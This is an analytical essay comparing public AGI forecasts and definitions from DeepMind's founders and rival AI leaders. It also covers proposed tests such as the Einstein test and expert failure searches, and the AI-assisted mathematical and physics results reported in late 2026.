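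Legg seems most likely to have meant minimal AGI, or something slightly easier. The milestones and the word "roughly" both suggest this, and full AGI fits poorly with his expectation that human-level machines would have weaknesses. So even if Marcus's charge is partly right, the steady forecast probably doesn't hide a slip of three to six years. Some doubt will remain because Legg described his target in three words and nobody pressed him on what they meant until years later.

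### Hassabis's list of requirements

Hassabis's public list of requirements for AGI has grown. In 2023 reporters described his AGI as human-level intelligence. By January 2026 the list included new theories of physics, new genres of art, and physical skill. He might have raised his standard as systems improved, or spelled out one he had always held.

Hassabis's claim to have always treated invention as a benchmark dates from January 2025 and rests on his own memory. But it fits his old pitch to investors, which makes little sense if AGI is only as capable as a typical person. He has also kept invention among his benchmarks since then. Kanchwala reports that the October 2026 forecast came with the Einstein test, which cuts off the system's knowledge at 1911.

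The dates provide a further check, because Hassabis's forecasts should have moved later if he had been adding requirements. In January 2025 he required invention and expected AGI between 2028 and 2030. In October 2026 he still required it and expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. Adding invention can't explain the late dates he gave in between, because he already required it. His requirements may still have changed in one respect, if he has dropped physical skill.

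So he was probably making an old standard explicit, at least for invention. This supports the view that his definition was demanding, but not that it kept his date steady, since he gave dates several years apart under much the same standard.

His list of missing abilities has shrunk slowly, which strengthens the objection that it is hard to reconcile with a short forecast. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and invention as missing, and said that systems were inconsistent. In April 2026, Tom's Guide reports, he named continual learning, memory and reasoning, and still wanted systems to be more consistent. Six months later, he put AGI only two or three years away.

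Hassabis might answer that a list of missing abilities is a poor measure of progress, because "reasoning" can stay on it while systems go from failing school mathematics to solving problems that defeat most mathematicians. He also had new evidence from agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to them, and he has called today's agents practically a rehearsal for AGI. They are a fair reason to expect faster progress on planning and reasoning, but a weaker reason to expect continual learning or invention, the abilities he has most clearly said nobody has solved. He hasn't publicly explained why those should arrive within two to three years.

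### Forecasts as messages

People also make forecasts to influence their listeners. After Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that he had used some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. He was talking about his language generally, and Tom's Guide doesn't report that he shortened any date for this purpose. But since he wants to hurry people, listeners should be slower to treat his shorter windows purely as a report of what he believes.

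Other reports from that autumn fit the same purpose. Kanchwala relays an account of a Dublin summit where Hassabis warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. But he also argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, saying "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". He seems to want governments to prepare more than he wants them to legislate, and forecasting AGI soon is useful for that.

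Not all his incentives favor short forecasts. A laboratory head whose rivals say that AGI has arrived, or nearly has, gains by insisting that it hasn't. "Five to ten years" also had the advantage that nobody could soon prove it wrong, much like the twenty-year predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. He gave up that advantage in October 2026 with a range that ends in October 2029, which is some evidence that he believes the new forecast.

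Legg wants to influence people as well. He told Fry that far too few experts in law, economics and education were taking AGI seriously, and agreed that it felt a bit like March 2020, when people were still going to football matches despite epidemiologists' warnings. But he named 2028 in 2009, when he had little public influence and, by his own account, researchers who mentioned AGI risked being dismissed as cranks. If he had chosen the date for its effect, he would probably have changed it as his audience changed.

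A more likely influence on Legg is his reputation for consistency. Fry introduced the forecast as famous and praised him for keeping to it for more than a decade. Someone with that reputation would attract much more attention by changing the year than by changing the probability for the same year. When Legg revised the forecast in November 2026, he raised the probability and kept the year at 2028.

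## The view that the companies' forecasts cannot be compared

Press reports often set Legg's and Hassabis's dates beside those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk and Microsoft, as if they all predicted the same event. Critics of the comparison say that each company sets a different threshold for AGI. If they are right, a steady date at DeepMind and a slipping one elsewhere don't show who judges AI better, because the dates are for different events.

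### What the rivals are forecasting

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording still stands, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article. OpenAI's definition covers paid work, while Legg's covers the mental tasks people typically do. OpenAI requires a system to beat humans at most of the work, whereas Legg requires it only to match a typical person, but with no gaps. The charter also doesn't exclude manual labour, so a system that did every office job well but no physical work would still leave a large part of the economy to people.

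OpenAI also defines AGI more loosely, as systems that are generally smarter than humans (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). This definition includes nothing about work or autonomy, so someone could argue that a system meets it by doing well in exams.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes the term AGI and makes forecasts about "powerful AI" instead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would have no body, but it would use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and control existing robots and laboratory equipment. There would be enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The abilities he describes are close to those Hassabis requires, though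 Amodei says "most" where Hassabis says "all". Neither DeepMind founder mentions speed or the number of copies.

Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, has forecast at least two different events. In April 2024 he guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes both statements. Musk didn't define "smarter", which could mean better at reasoning or better at everything. The later forecast is easier to check because it covers any task that doesn't involve moving physical objects.

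In a July 2023 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed a stage before AGI that he called artificial capable intelligence. To pass his test for it, an AI system would have to follow an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, while people only approved the main steps and signed the papers. Suleyman thought this could be as little as two years away.

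His test measures what a system can get done, whether or not it thinks like a person. Most people would fail it, and a fairly narrow system might pass. A tenfold return in a few months also depends partly on luck in the market, so one success would be weak evidence of a system's ability.

In February 2026 Suleyman gave the *Financial Times* a forecast for something else, human-level performance on most or all professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, dismissed it as hype. He cited an index on which AI could then do only 2.5% of online tasks, and a database of legal cases involving AI fabrications that had grown from 112 entries to 914 in under a year. The index is the better evidence. The database would have grown even if AI had become more accurate, because far more lawyers were using AI.

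### What Brockman said in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, as OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI had arrived, though with more reservations than the headlines suggest. According to Constantin, relaying *The Washington Post*, he left readers to decide for themselves and added, "I think we're there."

Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays an account of the same briefing from The New Stack, a technology news site. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general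 intelligence with Astra model release*, he also thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reported on 15 September that Brockman had repeated the claim in an interview with the investment firm a16z. So this was his considered opinion and he was happy to publicise it, though OpenAI had made no formal finding.

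It's also unclear which definition Brockman was applying. He mentioned that models had solved century-old mathematical problems and could be used to speed up the economy. The mathematics has little to do with the charter. OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in the launch materials. That omission doesn't show that Astra falls short, and a high score wouldn't have settled the matter, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than jobs that last for months. But what OpenAI published that day didn't allow outsiders to check Brockman's claim against the charter.

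Days before the launch, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. Hassabis had complained in January that people were in danger of turning AGI into one. The two men agree about the problem, but Hassabis wants a strict definition that everyone keeps to, while Altman has been losing interest in the word since at least August 2025, when he told CNBC that it was not very useful. Siegler thinks Brockman accepted what the word had become and used it to sell a product.

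### The contract with Microsoft

OpenAI shares part of its revenue with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Until April 2026, those payments were to end once OpenAI reached AGI. According to press reports relayed by Tech Trenches, the companies' 2023 contract tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

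OpenAI would have gained from a low bar for declaring AGI, because an early declaration would have stopped the payments, while Microsoft would have gained from a high one. The profit figure was a high bar, so it suited Microsoft. For comparison, OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, before any costs, was $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*.

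On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the deal. The payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Brockman's announcement came 129 days later, and Tech Trenches treats the sequence as significant, but the launch of a much stronger model explains the timing just as well. The new deal also removed the most obvious financial motive for declaring AGI early, which makes the claim a little more credible than it would have been in 2025. But OpenAI now risks little by making the claim, because no panel has to confirm it and no payment depends on it. The claim is therefore weak evidence that anything changed in September except OpenAI's willingness to use the word.

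By then, OpenAI had used at least three tests for AGI: economically valuable work, general smartness and profit. A system could pass one and fail the others, so even two forecasts from OpenAI may not be comparable.

### Whether the rivals' dates moved more

People who praise DeepMind's founders for steadiness usually assume that their rivals kept revising. The main statements are these:

| Who | When | Event | Date given |
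|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | August 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025–August 2026 |
| Suleyman | July 2023 | Artificial capable intelligence | July 2025 at the earliest |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
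| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | January 2027–January 2028 at the earliest |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most or all professional tasks | February–August 2027 |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI that does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI | Already here |

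The January 2025 statements by Amodei and Altman come from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

Amodei's record is the most disputed. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, accuses him of claiming in August 2023 that AGI would come in two to three years and then quietly moving the deadline. But in the interview in question, with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei's answer depended on the threshold. He gave two or three years for a model that would seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. That is a far lower bar than powerful AI, and systems had arguably met it by August 2026.

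Amodei has moved his date for powerful AI by about a year since he started forecasting it. In October 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, and in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he thought it could be as little as one to two years away. Both were earliest dates, and each time he added that it might take much longer. An "as early as" forecast isn't wrong if the year passes without powerful AI, so his small revisions deserve less credit than Legg's, which came with a probability.

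Hassabis's forecast moved further than Amodei's, first later and then earlier. The midpoint of Hassabis's window was January 2029 at the start of 2025, June 2033 in December 2025 and April 2029 in October 2026. Amodei's midpoint moved from about the end of 2026, in his January 2025 statement, to July 2027 a year later. The two midpoints were almost six years apart in January 2026. Hassabis's move to an earlier date had narrowed the gap to 21 months by October, if Amodei hadn't changed his mind in the meantime.

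Musk's record is worse. Marcus says that Musk pushed his date back from 2025 to 2027, which isn't quite right, because the 2027 forecast is probably for a harder event. But 2025 ended without an AI smarter than any human, so his first forecast failed whatever he meant by the second. When Altman said in 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", he was talking about how slowly businesses and customers change their habits, according to Asianet Newsable. A reader could easily take the remark for a retreat on AGI.

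Rivals' dates moved more than Legg's, but some moved less than Hassabis's. DeepMind looks steady because its rivals are being compared with Legg.

### How the leaders' forecasts have scored

Todd scored the company leaders' forecasts in October 2026 and found that someone who had read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well over the previous year and a half.

He scored quantities that had a clear answer, including results on difficult mathematics and programming problems, the length of task that AI could complete, the share of work tasks that people did with AI's help, and the companies' revenue. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by the following September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic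 to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July.

None of this tests a forecast of AGI. The scoring supports the leaders' sense of the near future, and it's hard to say how much further ahead it applies. Todd's rule could mean that leaders are typically up to a year early, or that they underestimate the wait by a factor of up to three. For a six-month forecast, both readings give a wait of up to 18 months, but they differ for longer forecasts. The later limit of Amodei's January 2025 claim was the end of 2027, 35 months ahead. The first reading moves that limit to the end of 2028, and the second moves it to October 2033.

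A stricter method gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks well-known predictions as hits or misses. By early September it had graded five of its eleven predictions. The only hit was the prediction that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

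The two results are compatible. A leader whose forecasts are always six months too early misses every deadline but still comes far closer than someone who expected the same things ten years later. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Neither method can tell us much about Legg's forecast before the end of 2028.

### Attempts at a common scale

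Several groups of researchers have tried to make claims about AGI comparable by putting them on one scale.

Levels of AGI, a framework Google DeepMind presented in a 2023 paper co-written by Legg, rates AI systems by performance and generality. Its performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (90th percentile), "virtuoso" (99th percentile) and "superhuman". In the paper, AlphaFold ranked as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

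The levels help to sort claims. Legg's minimal AGI sits near "competent", and Hassabis's AGI, which would have to match Einstein and Mozart, is beyond "virtuoso". But a system reaches a level by performing at that standard on most tasks, while Legg requires it on all tasks. The framework also doesn't include tests, so two people can agree on the levels and disagree about where a given system belongs.

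Burnell and colleagues tried to fill that gap in 2026 with a taxonomy of ten mental faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They want to test AI systems on each faculty with private tasks that developers haven't seen, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then report how the system compares with those adults on each faculty separately, so that a weakness in memory is visible even if the system reasons well.

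Beating the median person on all ten faculties would be harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would manage it (0.5<sup>10</sup> is 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be larger, but it is surely well under half. A system that matched a typical person on every faculty would therefore do something most people cannot, which supports the claim that Legg's bar is demanding.

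Even so, the standard is looser than Legg's. Each faculty's score may average over many tasks, so a system could fail one task badly and still beat the median. The framework doesn't list creativity separately because it's hard to measure objectively, although it includes related abilities such as generating varied ideas, so it can't be used to tell whether a system meets Hassabis's requirement for invention. Burnell and colleagues treat speed and how a system tends to behave as separate things to measure. They illustrated the method with hypothetical systems and said several faculties, including learning and attention, still lacked good tests.

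*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives two real systems a single score each. It defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the depth of its mental abilities. It divides the leading psychological theory of human abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, and adapts tests designed for people. On this scale, where AGI is 100%, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Marcus, who had objected that Legg's standard, a typical person, was too low, is a co-author.

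It is tempting to turn the two scores into a date. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, putting AGI early in 2029, the same year in which Hassabis's October window ends. The scores by domain show why nobody should rely on this:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
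| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |

GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, and these three domains account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Extrapolating from the total scores means assuming that progress in mathematics and reasoning will carry over to areas where there had been none. The largest gap, storing new memories, is the continual learning that both DeepMind founders say is missing. A system with no lasting memory could also score 90%, which looks close to AGI, and still fail Legg's test completely.

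The score leaves out physical skill and specialised professional knowledge, and its designers say it doesn't directly predict automation. It therefore can't be converted into OpenAI's charter definition. Burnell and colleagues also think that earlier efforts, including this score, cover human cognition incompletely and don't compare systems with people rigorously enough.

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues review the definitions of AGI. They describe AGI as a family of related concepts and distinguish between a system that can do the work, its use across the economy, and the changes to society that follow. They adopt a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter, except that a system need only match people, not outperform them.

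They conclude that definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often still reach very different forecasts. The researchers based this judgment on reading the literature and did not measure how much definitions matter. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. But the conclusion fits the example of Legg and Hassabis, who worked at one laboratory for sixteen years and whose dates still differed by several years in 2025, only partly because of their definitions.

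### Comparing dates by entailment

Two forecasts of different events can still be compared if one event includes the other. Suppose that event H can't happen unless event E has already happened. Then for any date t:

chance of H by t ≤ chance of E by t

So nobody's 50% date for H should come before their 50% date for E. A 50% date for the harder event therefore implies a 50% date for the easier one that is no later, which a reader can check against someone else's forecast of the easier event.

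Hassabis's AGI must be able to do whatever human minds can do, so it includes Legg's minimal AGI. In October 2026 he expected his AGI between October 2028 and October 2029, which means he must also expect minimal AGI by then. Legg's 50% date for minimal AGI, calculated from his 65% estimate, is between April and July 2028, so the two forecasts agree.

Hassabis and Legg disagree about full AGI. Hassabis's January 2026 definition of AGI requires the kind of invention that separates Legg's full AGI from his minimal AGI. Adding Legg's gap of three to six years to his new 50% date for minimal AGI puts full AGI between April 2031 and July 2034. That range starts 18 months after Hassabis's forecast window ends.

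Working backwards makes the conflict clearer. If full AGI arrives by October 2029, and comes at least three years after minimal AGI, then minimal AGI must have arrived by October 2026. Hassabis made his forecast that month, only weeks after Legg had said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

The conflict would disappear if Hassabis required only that a system have the potential for great discoveries, or if he had lowered his standard since January. He probably hasn't lowered it for invention, since he included the Einstein test with his October forecast. Legg may also have shortened the gap he gave in December 2025. If none of these is true, the two men disagree about how long AI will take to go from ordinary ability to the best that humans have achieved.

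The method also works for Musk. AI that does anything digital better than people would do nearly every cognitive task that people typically do, so his forecast of such AI by the end of 2027 is also a forecast of minimal AGI, or something very close to it. Legg's 65% by the end of 2028 covers 25 months, and the end of 2027 is 13 months in. Spreading the 65% evenly gives 65% × 13/25, or about 34%, by then. A constant monthly chance gives 1 − 0.35<sup>13/25</sup>, or about 42%. Legg's forecast therefore implies that even minimal AGI, the easier event, will probably not have arrived by the end of 2027, so different definitions can't explain his disagreement with Musk.

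The comparison fails for OpenAI and Anthropic because AGI as OpenAI defines it and powerful AI as Amodei defines it could each arrive without the other. Suppose that AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires, but none of it could match a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. OpenAI's definition would be met, but Amodei's would not. Now suppose that a data centre held millions of AIs as capable as brilliant scientists and programmers, but there were too few robots for them to do the building, nursing and cooking. Powerful AI would exist, but OpenAI's definition of AGI might not be met. So Brockman's claim that AGI was here in September 2026 doesn't contradict Amodei's view that powerful AI was still to come.

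Much of the difficulty in comparing the forecasts comes from the word "most" in OpenAI's definition. A system that outperforms people at most work can still fail at some task that almost anyone can do, so meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't guarantee meeting Legg's definition of minimal AGI either. Someone could accept everything Brockman said about Astra and still give minimal AGI no better than even odds of arriving by 2028.

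## How anyone would tell that the bar has been met

In September 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought that AGI had arrived, and Legg thought it was too early to say so. Without a test that both accept, neither can show that the other is wrong. Forecasts need such a test too, because without one Legg and Hassabis must each decide case by case whether a system has met his own bar. Their forecasts may then stay steady more because of how they react to each new system than because of how they define AGI.

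Both men have suggested letting people hunt for a system's failures until they give up. Hassabis has also proposed the Einstein test, in which developers train a system only on knowledge from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself.

### The Einstein test

Reports of Hassabis's test give two cut-off dates. 程 (2026) describes one version in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, where the system receives all scientific knowledge from before 1901 and has to derive what Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, his explanations of the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion, and E = mc². In the version that came with the October 2026 forecast, knowledge stops at 1911 and the target is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. 程 dates the 1901 version to February 2026, but Hassabis himself named 1911 that month.

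The choice of cut-off date changes what the test measures. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and calculated that gravity bends light. A system with knowledge up to 1911 would therefore start with his first steps toward general relativity. A 1901 cut-off removes those steps, but it also removes evidence that he had. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light doesn't give more energy to the electrons it knocks out of a metal, and Einstein's 1905 paper explained that result. A system could fail this part of the test because it lacked a result that Einstein had read in a journal.

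Academic researchers have drawn up a stricter protocol. The developers hand over the system's design and training procedure, and a committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and supplies a dataset of what people knew before it. The testers describe the problem scientists faced at the time and act as research assistants, giving the system the result of any experiment possible then. The run ends when the system claims success, gives a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better.

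The committee should choose the breakthrough only after the developers submit their system. Hassabis has already told every developer to prepare for relativity, and a laboratory that wanted to pass could adjust its training until the model produced the right theory.

The testers' description of the problem is harder to get right. One suggestion in the protocol is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and because it is a consequence of special relativity, the question would give away part of the answer. Even a neutral question reveals that there is a problem worth solving and that somebody has solved it, which nobody could have told Einstein.

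In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing for this missing step by taking a recent discovery that a model can't know about and seeing whether the model starts asking the right questions. This avoids the need for old text, but the judges would have to recognise a good question, and they would already know the answer.

### Running the test

Today's models were all trained on text about relativity, so a proper test needs a new model. Michael Hla has trained one on text from before 1900. Filtering by date doesn't keep out all later knowledge, because a scan of an 1890 book may include a modern preface, and a library catalogue may list a reprint under its original year. Knowledge can also leak through the developers, who know the answer, and through any modern model they use to grade the new one's work.

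Old text is also scarce. The Harvard Library collection of nearly a million public-domain books, which the university released for AI training in 2025, contains about 242 billion tokens, and many of those books date from after 1900. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 60 times as many. A model trained only on old books might fail because it had too little text to learn to reason well, so its failure would be weak evidence about whether AI can invent.

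Hassabis could reply that people learn from far less text than any language model, so a system that needs trillions of tokens already lacks something. Legg told Patel that human memory is part of what lets people learn from few examples. But that reply is about learning, which testers can examine much more easily without recreating the text available in 1900.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the shortage of old text by testing existing models. They rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the field's terms, and ask the models to reconstruct the solutions. This is practical, but a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it, so a correct answer could come from memory rather than reasoning. Rewording the puzzle makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

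A model that generates thousands of speculative theories may produce something like relativity among them. If the testers pick it out, they have done the hardest part themselves, so a fair test should make the system commit to one answer. Success on a single historical case could also depend on a lucky choice of breakthrough, and the protocol does not specify how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce.

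Elon Musk objected that the test defines superintelligence, since Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. Hassabis answers that he is measuring what the human brain makes possible, but the objection still affects how to interpret a failure. Nearly every physicist alive in 1905 had access to the same journals as Einstein and didn't find special relativity, so a system that fails has done no worse than they did. A failure would therefore be only weak evidence that AI lacks a human ability, though a clean pass would be strong evidence that it can invent.

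### Searching for failures

Legg's test has two stages. He told Patel that no single achievement, such as finishing Minecraft or getting full marks on a standard benchmark, would convince him. He would want a suite of tests he felt was very comprehensive, and a measure of how well people do on each. Once a system had passed, people would deliberately look for things that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they found none, he would conclude that "we're probably there".

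He accepts that an undiscovered gap might remain, but thinks it wouldn't matter for practical purposes. The Decoder reports that in the December 2025 version, the human teams spend months searching for gaps with access to every detail of the system. That access makes the test much more demanding. Testers who can see that a model's network stays frozen after release know to give it a job that requires weeks of learning, and might find in a few days a gap that ordinary users could miss for months.

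Hassabis has described a similar test. In May 2025, at Google's developer conference, he said that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in an AGI, whereas one person could find a hole in the systems of the time within minutes. Two months later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he would run a system through tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then give it to a few hundred of the world's leading experts for a month or two.

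Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the search matters. Suppose that a flaw shows up in a fraction f of the tasks that testers think of, and that they try n tasks. Then:

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

One person trying 20 tasks in a day gives a sample of 20, while 300 experts each trying 20 tasks a day for 60 days would give a sample of 360,000.

| Share of tasks that expose the flaw | Chance that one person finds it in a day | Chance that 300 experts find it in 60 days |
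|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 30% |

The formula assumes that testers choose tasks at random. Experts who aim at suspected weaknesses would do better than that, but if they all think alike they might do worse. A few hundred leading mathematicians and scientists may be very good at finding errors in a proof but never think to ask which of two cars in a picture is further away. Hassabis needs such experts because his bar includes the best that humans have done. For Legg's bar, a varied group of ordinary people might make better testers.

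Neither man has said exactly what counts as a flaw. Any human would make thousands of mistakes in 360,000 attempts, so a single wrong answer can't count as a flaw. On Legg's definition, a flaw is a kind of task on which the system does worse than a typical person, which can be hard to establish. Suppose people get a certain kind of question right 95% of the time and a system gets it right 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, testers would need about 430 answers from the system and 430 from people. They could do this for a few suspected flaws but hardly for every one.

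Anyone can spot a dramatic failure without such statistics, as when a system solves an advanced problem and then repeatedly miscounts the lines meeting at a point. People will disagree once only small or rare shortfalls remain, and the answer will then depend on who is judging. Legg spoke of a test suite that he himself felt was comprehensive. Both founders work for a company that sells AI, and only the developer can grant the full access that Legg wants. OpenAI no longer needs an independent panel to confirm a declaration of AGI.

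### New science in 2026

The results of autumn 2026 are the closest thing yet to a test of Hassabis's requirement for invention. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI wrote its full result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the unreleased model that produced the Navier–Stokes result. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors.

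The Riemann hypothesis was an even more sought-after result. It states that the zeta function equals zero only at some known points and at points on a single line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's Claude model. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published only a four-page note and a Lean library of 17 million lines, without a conventional paper.

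A day after Alpöge released his proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave four reasons for accepting it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked and accepted the reasoning.

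A checking program might have a fault that a false proof could exploit. The communities address this in the statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the outcome. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had also completed his own technical checks, and Inc. Russia reports that all the main ones succeeded.

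So there is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but it is much less certain who deserves the credit. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and says he steered it towards a promising approach, after which it outpaced him. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which relays *The Washington Post*, says it wasn't clear at first how much each had contributed or how much computing power they had used. Lean can check a proof but can't show where its ideas came from. The main source on that is Alpöge, who works for the company that built the model. He announced the proof in the week that Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

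Mathematicians also don't understand the proof yet. Alpöge admits that he doesn't follow all of it, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the solution came from AI. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president, Martin Bridson, points out that the rules date from before AI.

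Physicists reported results in the same month. These are less settled, because a computer can check a derivation but can't show that nature follows it. The table shows the status of the main claims at the end of November.

| Result | Where the problem came from | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, by OpenAI | A long-standing problem with a Clay prize | OpenAI wrote the full result in Lean |
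| Riemann hypothesis, by Alpöge with Claude | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Independent checkers accepted the Lean proof |
| The Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, by Nathaniel Craig with GPT-6 Astra | Physicists had tried for more than 50 years | Craig says practical use needs further research |
| A mathematical approach to quantum gravity, by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran with GPT-6 Astra | One of the basic open problems of physics | Physicists are still debating the 83-page paper |

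In all four cases, people had set the problem long before AI worked on it. Giorgos Evangelopoulos, writing in *The Books' Journal* in October, compared such systems to someone who finds a needle after others have built the barn and pointed out where to look. He thought choosing which problems to set was still a human job, and the more interesting half of the work.

### Proving a conjecture and posing one

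Hassabis's distinction between proving and posing can look like an excuse. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the news, that AI can't be truly creative because no AI has independently come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts.

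The charge doesn't fit Hassabis, who had set this requirement long before the proof. In June 2026, 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦* also reported his view that the next hurdle for AI was to start posing questions rather than to answer harder ones.

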